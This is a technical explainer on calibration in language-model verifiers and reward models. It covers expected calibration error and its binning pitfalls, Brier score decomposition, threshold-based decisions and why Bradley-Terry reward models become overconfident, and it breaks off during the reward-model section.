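# Overconfident language-model verifiers: how calibration is measured, what temperature scaling repairs, and whether calibrated rewards help

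## What is a calibrated verifier, and when does calibration matter?

A verifier is any model, rule or procedure that scores whether a language model's output is correct or good. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers use verifiers during training, where the score is the reward that the language model learns to increase. After training, a program may use the score to decide whether to show an answer to the user, discard it, try again or pass it to a person.

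Many verifiers output a confidence between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability that the answer is correct. A verifier is calibrated when this reading is accurate, so that 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. It is overconfident when fewer are. The difference decides the outcome in some uses of a verifier but has no effect in others, including one of the most common.

### The kinds of verifier

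An outcome reward model takes a problem and a finished solution and outputs one number. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built one for grade-school arithmetic in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model, labeled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model on those labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, the second model scored 100 new solutions and the system returned the highest-scoring one. Because a solution with faulty reasoning but the right final answer is labeled correct, the model's output is an estimate of the probability that the final answer is correct. Models of this type can make a prediction after every token; *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) uses the prediction at the last token as the score for the whole solution.

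The raw output of such a network is a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.9, and a logit of 4.6 becomes 0.99. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

A process reward model can also score an unfinished solution, step by step. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) interprets the normalised score as the probability that the language model will reach a correct answer if it continues from that step. The right score therefore depends on which model continues, and the same unfinished solution should score higher with a strong model than with a weak one.

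The reward models behind chat assistants usually learn from human choices between two answers. Their standard loss function follows the Bradley–Terry model of paired contests, which sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both would not change it. For example, the scores 3.2 and 1.7, taken from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), differ by 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% chance that a rater picks the first answer, but neither score is itself a probability.

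A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Its output is text, and there are two common ways to get a number from it. The first is to read the probability the model gave to the verdict token, such as "Yes" or "True". (If only two tokens are possible, this is the sigmoid again, applied to the difference between their logits.) *Generative Verifiers* (2024) uses this kind of score, taking the probability of "Yes" from a model trained specifically for the task. The second way is to ask the model to state a number, which is called verbalized confidence.

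In self-rating, the model that wrote the answer also rates it, using the same two methods. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then evaluate whether it was true. They named the resulting probability P(True), a term still in use.

Heuristic checks need no learned scorer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) lists several common ones: an exact match with a reference answer, a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, and a set of test cases that code must pass in full. Each returns pass or fail, and treating a pass as settled amounts to giving it a confidence of 1. Another heuristic is a vote, in which the system samples several answers to one question and takes the share that agree as the confidence, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. *How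 Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this scale is coarse, because ten samples allow only multiples of 0.1.

### Calibration and discrimination

Write S for the verifier's score. The verifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | S = s) = s for every value s.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give essentially this definition for classifiers, and add that no practical system meets it exactly and that no finite sample is enough to check it fully. The usual workaround is to group answers into bins of similar confidence. Calibration also depends on the population of questions and answers. A verifier that is calibrated on one language model's answers to school arithmetic can be badly miscalibrated on competition problems or on another model's answers.

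Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well a verifier scores right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026), so a verifier that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

Calibration is separate from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two verifiers score the same ten answers, six right and four wrong. The first gives every answer 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers are right, but it can't tell them apart, so its AUROC is 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same constant-score case as a warning. The second verifier gives the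 six right answers 0.99 and the four wrong ones 0.95. Its AUROC is 1, but its calibration is terrible because none of the answers it scored 0.95 are right.

In real systems, good calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones don't always go together. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated samples. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.04 for both signals, with any difference between them within the noise. But sample agreement had more than twice the resolution, a measure of how well a score sorts answers into those more and less likely to be correct. The factor of two is rough because the pooled figures use a different set of questions for each signal. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that, across several model families,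 confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but had large calibration errors.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one; lower is better. If an answer has true probability p of being correct, the expected score for stating c works out as

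p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when c = p, so the true probability is the single best report. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. A rule that is merely proper allows other reports to tie with the true probability. The logarithmic score, −log c for a correct answer and −log(1 − c) for an incorrect one, is also strictly proper, but its penalty for a wrong answer at confidence 1 is infinite.

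Some plausible scoring rules reward overconfidence. One example is the absolute difference between a forecaster's confidence and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the event has a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1.0 gives only 0.30. This rule is therefore unsuitable for training a model to report its confidence.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, write the mean of a proper score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right. For the ten answers above, uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The constant verifier has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its Brier score is 0.24. The verifier with the perfect ranking has the largest possible discrimination, 0.24, but its miscalibration is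 0.36, so its Brier score is 0.36. A good Brier score is therefore evidence of overall quality, but a bad one doesn't show whether calibration or discrimination is at fault.

### How verifiers enter training

The language model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes this sequence for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the last step. PPO clips each update to keep it small and uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the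 policy directly on the pairs, with a supervised loss that favours the preferred answer over the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with an automatic correct-or-incorrect signal, such as a match with a known answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic, as the usual algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, correctness provides no training signal.

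### Where calibration makes no difference

The most familiar use of a verifier, as in the arithmetic experiment of Cobbe and colleagues, is to score many candidate answers to one prompt and keep the best. This procedure, called best-of-N, depends only on the order of the scores, so applying any strictly increasing function to all of them leaves the same candidate on top. For example, the first of three candidates wins whether the scores are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 or 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Park and colleagues make this point for best-of-N and for beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the top few at each step. AUROC also depends only on order, so such a function doesn't change it either. A preference reward model can pick the best candidate perfectly well even though its scores were never probabilities.

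Good calibration does not show that a verifier can choose between two answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, with a verifier that gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. The verifier is perfectly calibrated and its pooled AUROC is high, but it gives any two answers to the same question the same score.

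Their experiments, with nine models and four datasets, support this. They weighted the votes among sampled answers using four kinds of self-rating. A stated 0 or 1 had the smallest calibration error of the four (0.005, after rescaling) but cut the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by only 10%. P(True) had a calibration error of 0.030 and cut the number by 46%. How often the right answer outscored a wrong one to the same question did predict the savings. This happened 52% of the time for the stated 0 or 1, barely above chance, and 62% for P(True). Four methods are too few to establish a general law, but the mechanism is clear enough, because weighting votes helps when right answers get more weight than wrong ones.

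### Where calibration decides the outcome

Things change as soon as the system compares a score with a fixed number and not with another score.

Suppose a system publishes every answer that scores 0.9 or more and holds back the rest. By the rule that Dimitriadis and colleagues give, this threshold is right when publishing a wrong answer is nine times as bad as holding back a right one. Take 100 answers that score exactly 0.9. If the verifier is calibrated, 10 of them are wrong, so publishing them all gives a loss of 10 × 9 = 90, and holding them all back gives a loss of 90 × 1 = 90. The two losses are equal, as they should be at the threshold. But if only 70 of the answers are right, publishing gives a loss of 30 × 9 = 270, and holding back gives a loss of 70. The system still publishes them, with three times as many errors as its operators expect, because the scores are the same in both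 cases.

The verifier in this example may rank answers very well. If answers scored 0.97 are right 90% of the time, moving the threshold to 0.97 fixes the system, though someone has to check a batch of answers by hand to find that out. If no group of top-scoring answers is 90% right, no threshold will work, and the problem is poor discrimination.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested something close to this in *Trust or Escalate*. GPT-4 picked the better of two summaries, and the target was 90% agreement with human raters. Accepting every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9, which assumes perfect calibration, met the target in 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on 500 labelled comparisons did little better, at 47.5%, presumably because a threshold that barely reaches 90% on one sample often misses it on the next. The paper's own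 method leaves a margin for sampling error and tries cheaper judges first. It met the target in 90.8% of splits, but it gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the comparisons, against 89.6% for the 0.9 cutoff. These success rates don't show how far below the target the failed runs fell.

The experiment also qualifies the case for calibration, because a threshold chosen using labelled data only requires scores to be in roughly the right order. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) chooses thresholds this way for a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and an expensive one takes over when P(True) is low. It tries a range of cut-offs on training data and keeps the most profitable. Calibrated scores are useful when there are no labels for the task, or when costs change and the threshold has to change with them.

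Deciding whether to abstain or hand a case to a person also depends on a threshold. Guo and colleagues describe a diagnostic network that should pass a patient to a doctor when its confidence is low. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when its uncertainty is above a limit. If the uncertainty stays high, it gives no verdict and flags the case for human review. When these systems are overconfident, the cases that most need a second look don't get one.

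Weighting votes uses the whole scale, not just one point on it. For independent voters on a yes-or-no question, the weight that minimises errors is the log-odds of each voter's accuracy, log(p / (1 − p)), a result that *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) credits to Nitzan and Paroush. A voter who is right 70% of the time should get a weight of 0.85. If that voter's accuracy is overestimated as 90%, the weight becomes 2.20, enough to overrule two equally accurate voters with correct weights. Taubenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by tuning the spread of the weights on held-out questions, which again requires labels.

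Finally, calibration matters when a system uses a verifier's scores to decide how much computation to use on a problem. If the scores overstate the chance of success, the system stops sampling too early.

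## How is expected calibration error measured, and what can it hide?

A threshold of 0.9 works as intended only if the verifier is calibrated near 0.9, so anyone who sets one needs to measure calibration. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE depends on both the verifier and how the evaluator groups the scores, and sometimes the grouping matters more.

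### The formula and the reliability diagram

To compute ECE, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, defined ECE this way for two-class classifiers, with ten bins. If bin b holds n_b of the n cases, conf(b) is its average confidence and acc(b) is the share of its cases that are correct, then

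ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Suppose a verifier gives 100 verdicts and uses only three scores, each of which falls in its own bin.

| Score | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.17. The verifier's mean confidence is 0.85 and its accuracy is 0.68, which also differ by 0.17. ECE can never be smaller than this overall difference, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

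|mean confidence − accuracy| = |Σ_b (n_b / n) × (conf(b) − acc(b))| ≤ ECE

ECE equals the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy when every bin errs in the same direction, as it does here, where all three bins are overconfident. If ECE is larger than that difference, the verifier is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. ECE can't be smaller than the difference, whatever bins the evaluator chose, so readers can calculate a lower bound on ECE from published mean confidence and accuracy.

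A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Perfectly calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, and overconfident bins fall below it, as all three do here. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds. The point at 0.55 looks as reliable as the point at 0.95, but it rests on ten verdicts and would be above the diagonal if one more of them had been correct.

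### Opposite errors cancel inside a bin

Suppose 50 answers are scored 0.92 and all are correct, while another 50 are scored 0.98 and 45 are correct. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 fall between 0.9 and 1.0. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so ECE is 0. With fifteen equal-width bins, an edge at 0.933 separates the two groups. Confidence is 0.08 below accuracy in the first group and 0.08 above it in the second, so ECE is 0.08.

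Both bin counts are in current use. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins, and *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) uses fifteen. The ten-bin result is also more than a small inaccuracy, because this verifier tends to score wrong answers above correct ones. All five wrong answers are in the higher-scoring group, and the verifier's AUROC is 0.24.

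Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true error. They also proved that for any choice of bins, and any verifier whose scores vary continuously, some pattern of right and wrong answers gives a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. That pattern is contrived, but they found a milder underestimate when they recalibrated a real image classifier and measured its error on 25,000 held-out images. With 15 bins, the measured error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. These figures are for the root-mean-square version of the error, but the paper reports the same pattern for ECE.

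Pooling test sets can also cancel calibration errors. If a verifier scores everything 0.8 and is right 95% of the time on an easy set and 65% on a hard set of the same size, the pooled ECE is 0, but the ECE on each set is 0.15. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* avoids this by computing ECE for each dataset and then averaging.

### Small bins make good calibration look bad

Finer bins reduce cancellation but leave fewer cases in each bin, which makes each bin's accuracy noisier. Because ECE takes absolute values, chance deviations in different bins add up instead of averaging out.

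If a perfectly calibrated verifier scores every answer in a bin of ten at 0.8, eight will be correct on average. Seven or nine are also common, and the count differs from eight by an average of 0.97. The bin therefore shows an average gap of about 0.10 even though the true gap is zero. This spurious gap shrinks with the square root of the bin size, to about 0.03 with 100 answers and 0.01 with 1,000.

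For the 100 verdicts in the table, a perfectly calibrated verifier with the same three scores would have an ECE of about 0.045 on average. An evaluator can estimate this baseline for any test set by keeping the scores, drawing each outcome at random with the stated probability, computing ECE, and averaging over many repetitions. The observed ECE of 0.17 is far above the baseline, but an ECE of 0.05 would not have been evidence of miscalibration.

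Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulation to study the problem. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers and fitted one curve to the distribution of scores and another to the accuracy at each score. Because the curves fix the true calibration error, they could draw synthetic test sets and measure how far each estimate was off. The standard estimate, with 15 equal-width bins, had the largest upward bias for perfectly calibrated models, which are the models calibration research is trying to produce.

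They also tested how much data it takes to detect miscalibration with a 5% rate of false alarms. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. The exact numbers depend on the curves they simulated and on their use of root-mean-square error, but the results are a concern for work on language models, where test sets are often small. Ibrahim and Zaki's test sets, for instance, have at most 500 items per task. A difference of two or three points between two models on one such task is weak evidence about which is better calibrated.

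Noise in the measure can also lead to choosing the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods for each of the ten classifiers and treated the best one according to their fitted curves as the correct choice. Selecting by standard ECE gave the correct method for three classifiers, while selecting by their own less biased estimate gave it for seven.

### A constant score has no calibration error

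Replacing all of a verifier's scores with its average accuracy brings its ECE to 0. If the verifier in the table gave every verdict a score of 0.68, its average accuracy, its ECE would be 0 and its AUROC 0.5.

When accuracy is high, a verifier can get a low ECE by reporting the same high confidence every time. For example, one that always reports 0.99 and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of 0.02. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about this problem in high-accuracy settings but still reports ECE because earlier work did.

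Low accuracy can produce the same effect. One of Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks is to label dialect features of Indian English. Verdict-0.15B, a small model that picks from a fixed list of labels and gives a probability for each, was right on 1.9% of the items and had an ECE of 0.086. By the inequality above, its mean confidence was at most 0.105. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 36.5% of the items and had an ECE of 0.280. The small model is better calibrated on this task because its confidence is low on average and its answers are almost always wrong.

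*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* provides a less extreme example, comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples. On the 842 questions for which the paper has every signal, the models were right 28% of the time. With ten bins, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033 and sample agreement 0.068, so stated confidence looks twice as good. But its resolution was half as large (0.032 against 0.064), and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because it stayed close to the average success rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, stated confidence after recalibration never went above 0.5. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

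### What the alternatives repair

**Equal-mass bins** each hold the same number of cases. Image classifiers give most images a very high score, so equal-width bins put nearly all of them in the top bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins reduced the bias of every binned estimate they tried on realistic data.

They also proposed a method, called a sweep, for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins before that happened. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for all its measurements of language models. The method assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. In the example with scores of 0.92 and 0.98, accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.9 with two bins, so the sweep uses a single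 bin and returns an error of 0. A reliability diagram is therefore worth checking before trusting the sweep's result.

**Debiased estimates** subtract the part of the error that noise would produce. The version that Kumar and colleagues analyse works with squared gaps and, for each bin, subtracts

acc(b) × (1 − acc(b)) / (n_b − 1)

If seven of ten answers scored 0.8 are correct, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.7 × 0.3 / 9 = 0.023, which leaves −0.013. The corrected estimate can be negative for a single sample, but for a calibrated verifier it averages zero across samples. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of labelled cases it needs to be accurate grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the uncorrected estimate needs cases in proportion to the number of bins. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the corrected estimate performed better than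 the sweep for perfectly calibrated models but worse for realistic, miscalibrated ones. Neither method can detect errors that cancel inside a bin.

**Maximum calibration error**, which Naeini and colleagues introduced together with ECE, is the largest gap in any bin. In the 100-verdict example it is 0.20. A single small bin can determine it, and that bin may be one nobody uses. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a maximum error of 0.22 for Claude Opus 4.5 but a gap of only 0.05 at the model's highest confidence level. For a system that acts only on that level, 0.05 is the relevant number. For almost all the other models in that test, the worst gaps were at the two highest levels, which an operator would most like to rely on.

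**Root-mean-square error** squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. In the example it is √0.031, or about 0.18.

**The signed gap** is mean confidence minus accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports it because, unlike ECE, it shows the direction of the error. It needs no bins, but overconfidence at one end of the scale can cancel underconfidence at the other.

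**Smooth ECE** deals with the jumps that bin edges cause. Suppose a verifier scores every answer 0.5 and half are correct, so its ECE is 0. If each correct answer's score rises to 0.501 and each wrong answer's score falls to 0.499, the exact ECE, computed without bins, rises to 0.499 because the scores now separate correct answers from wrong ones. Ten equal-width bins also give 0.499 because they have an edge at 0.5, while fifteen give 0 because both scores fall in the middle bin.

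*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes a more stable definition of the error, which is the average distance between the scores and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In this example the distance is at most 0.001, because moving every score back to 0.5 makes the predictor perfectly calibrated. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that if every score changes by at most some small amount, the distance also changes by at most that amount. However, *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that finding the distance exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, although good approximations exist.

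Błasiok and Nakkiran designed smooth ECE as a practical substitute. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes how it works. The method subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, then averages these differences over nearby scores with a bell-shaped weight. The weight is reflected at 0 and 1 so that the ends of the scale don't distort the result. A simple search can find the width of the bell that equals the smooth ECE itself, so the evaluator has nothing to choose. For the scores of 0.499 and 0.501, the smooth ECE is about 0.02.

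In *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), a smoothed reliability diagram mostly agreed with the binned one. Smoothing also doesn't help with the constant-score problem. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found smooth ECE plots hard to use for comparing recalibration methods, because they don't show how informative the scores remain after recalibration.

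**The Brier score** covers this last point. Kumar and colleagues write it as the squared calibration error plus a second term, often known as refinement. With scores grouped by value,

Brier = Σ_b (n_b / n) × (conf(b) − acc(b))² + Σ_b (n_b / n) × acc(b) × (1 − acc(b))

Refinement is the error that would remain if every score were replaced by the accuracy of its group. It equals uncertainty minus discrimination in the three-part split of Dimitriadis and colleagues. For the 100 verdicts, the calibration term is 0.031 and refinement is 0.2095, which add up to a Brier score of 0.2405. The constant verifier has a calibration term of 0 and a refinement of 0.2176, so its Brier score is better. But replacing the first verifier's scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 with 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50 lowers its Brier score to 0.2095 on these data. Changing the constant verifier's score to any other value cannot lower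 its Brier score below 0.2176.

The measures compare as follows for the three verifiers in this section.

| Measure | 100 verdicts, three scores | Always 0.68 | Scores 0.92 and 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, fifteen equal-width bins | 0.17 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Largest gap, by exact score | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Root-mean-square gap, by exact score | 0.18 | 0 | 0.08 |
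| Signed gap | +0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.241 | 0.218 | 0.051 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The third verifier has by far the lowest Brier score but is the worst at ranking answers. Its answers are 95% correct, which makes a low Brier score easy to get. Predicting 0.95 for every answer would give a slightly better score, 0.0475. Brier scores are comparable only on the same set of answers, or after subtracting the score of the best constant prediction.

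### Language models state only a few values

Most of these methods come from work on image classifiers, whose scores vary continuously. A language model that states its confidence in words tends to repeat a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers.

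Most of a model's ECE can come from the error at one or two confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. That group alone contributes 0.684 × 0.21, or about 0.14, of the model's total ECE of 0.15. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) puts answers with a stated confidence of exactly 100% in their own bin, so this error is at least visible.

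Round numbers also tend to fall exactly on bin edges. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* puts a score of 0.9 in the bin that ends at 0.9, while *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) puts a score on an edge in the bin that starts there. Suppose a model assigns 0.9 to 50 answers, all correct, and 1.0 to another 50, of which 45 are correct. With ten equal-width bins, ECE is 0.10 under the first rule, which separates the two groups, and 0 under the second, which puts both in the top bin. Reporting only the number and width of the bins is therefore not enough for a reader to reproduce the result.

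Dai and Wang measured how much ECE changes with the choice of bins when the answers and stated confidences stay the same. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. (They describe the change from ten to twenty as up to about 13%, but the figures in their table amount to 24%.) With ten equal-mass bins it was 0.051. For Llama 4 Maverick, switching from equal-width to equal-mass bins lowered ECE from 0.115 to 0.078. When the models used a scale from 0 to 20, the ECEs from the two kinds of bin differed by less than 0.01.

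Equal-mass bins are not a safe choice here, because they can split up answers with the same score, and this can raise ECE. For GPT-5.2, 42% of answers have the same stated value, so ten equal-mass bins must split that group across several bins, and the scores don't determine which answer goes where. In the 100-verdict example, ten bins of ten would divide the 60 verdicts scored 0.95 into six bins. If one of those bins happened to contain ten correct verdicts, it would be underconfident, and ECE would rise from 0.17 to 0.18 even if every other bin stayed overconfident.

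It is simpler to use one bin for each stated confidence value, which leaves no bin edges to choose and prevents errors at different values from cancelling within a bin. The debiased estimate suits this case well because Kumar and colleagues developed their guarantees for models that output a limited set of values. However, the guarantees require every value to be reasonably common, and some stated confidences are rare. An evaluator would have to merge the rare values or accept that their part of the estimate is mostly noise.

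### What to state alongside ECE

An evaluator who reports ECE should also give the number of cases, the number and type of bins, and the rule for scores that fall on a bin edge. The report should include the ECE that a perfectly calibrated verifier would get on the same scores, estimated by a simulation like the one above, or at least a confidence interval. If the test covers several datasets, the evaluator should say whether they were pooled. If the verifier was recalibrated before the measurement, the evaluator should say so and identify the data used to fit the recalibration.

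Accuracy and mean confidence are easy to report and show whether a verifier is overconfident or underconfident. AUROC and the Brier score expose a verifier that has a low ECE because it gives every answer the same confidence. The Brier score has more than one form, though. Ibrahim and Zaki list a value of 1.132 for one model that gives a probability to every label. The score for a single right-or-wrong outcome can't exceed 1, so this figure presumably adds up squared errors over all the labels and isn't comparable with the others. For stated confidences, a short table showing each common value, how often the model used it, and how often the model was right when it did is more informative than any summary statistic.

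Calibration results should also report how many responses lack a valid confidence. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* computes accuracy on all responses but calibration only on those with a valid confidence, which is reasonable as long as few are missing. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative number as its confidence on 4,389 of 7,977 items, apparently to decline to give an estimate. Ibrahim and Zaki excluded those items from the model's calibration figures, which therefore cover less than half of the test and probably not a random sample of it.

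## Why do trained reward models overestimate success?

A reward model can be overconfident because of its loss function, its training labels, the language model it scores, the difficulty of the problems, or the program that picks among the scored answers. Each cause needs a different repair. Many reward models also give higher scores to confident wording, which is a separate bias.

### A preference score has no fixed zero

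Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, the model could add one number to all its scores for one prompt and a different number to all its scores for another, and the loss would stay the same. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and c(x) depends on the prompt alone,

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The sigmoid turns the earlier scores of 3.2 and 1.7 into 0.96 and 0.85, as if both answers were probably right. Subtracting 4 from each score first gives 0.31 and 0.09, as if both were probably wrong, but both pairs of scores fit the training data equally well. A raw preference score is therefore not quite "overconfident", because nothing in its training made it an estimate of success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends a separate calibration layer for uses such as routing and safety checks, but a layer whose only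 input is the score can't remove an offset that varies from prompt to prompt.

Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the prompts' score offsets relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require both answers to share a prompt, and shows that cross-prompt pairs differ more in quality on average, which makes them easier to label correctly. If such comparisons linked every prompt, only one constant, shared by all prompts, would remain undetermined. The score would still measure what people prefer, which can differ from what is correct.

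### Log loss keeps falling as scores grow

A preference model estimates the probability that a person prefers one answer to another, and that estimate can be overconfident. If the model scores the preferred answer higher by a margin d, its loss on the pair is log(1 + e^(−d)). This loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, and it never reaches zero. Once the model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart until it ends or a penalty on large values stops it.

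Suppose a reward model has a margin of 2.2 on every pair, which corresponds to 90% confidence. It orders all its training pairs correctly and 90% of new pairs, so it is calibrated on the new pairs. Doubling the margins cuts the training loss from 0.105 to 0.012. On new pairs, the model's confidence rises to 98.8%, but it is still right 90% of the time, and its loss rises from 0.325 to 0.452. Its ranking of answers doesn't change. A verifier trained on right-or-wrong labels has the same problem because its loss has the same form.

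Disagreement in the labels limits this growth. If three of four annotators prefer answer A and all four labels go into training, the loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of log 3, or about 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. But developers commonly keep only the majority vote. This removes the disagreement from the training data, so the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the margin gets.

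### Do preference probabilities match annotator agreement?

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the right target for a preference probability as the chance that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer the answer. If a calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 0.8, 80% of annotators should prefer it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, so annotator error explains only a minority of them.

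They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on majority votes and on all the individual labels, and also tested Skywork, a large public reward model. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the answer it favoured, on MultiPref pairs it had not trained on.

| Reward model | No annotator rejected the majority's choice | Most annotators called it a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.76 |
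| Trained on majority votes | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained on all labels | 0.67 | 0.58 |

If annotators see no difference between two answers, the reward model should give each a probability near 0.5. The probability reported here is always that of the answer the model favours, so its average can't fall below 0.5, and ordinary noise explains some of the excess. Skywork's 0.76 is still hard to reconcile with a tie. Training on all labels lowers the probability, as expected from the argument about majority votes, but it does so for pairs on which annotators agree too.

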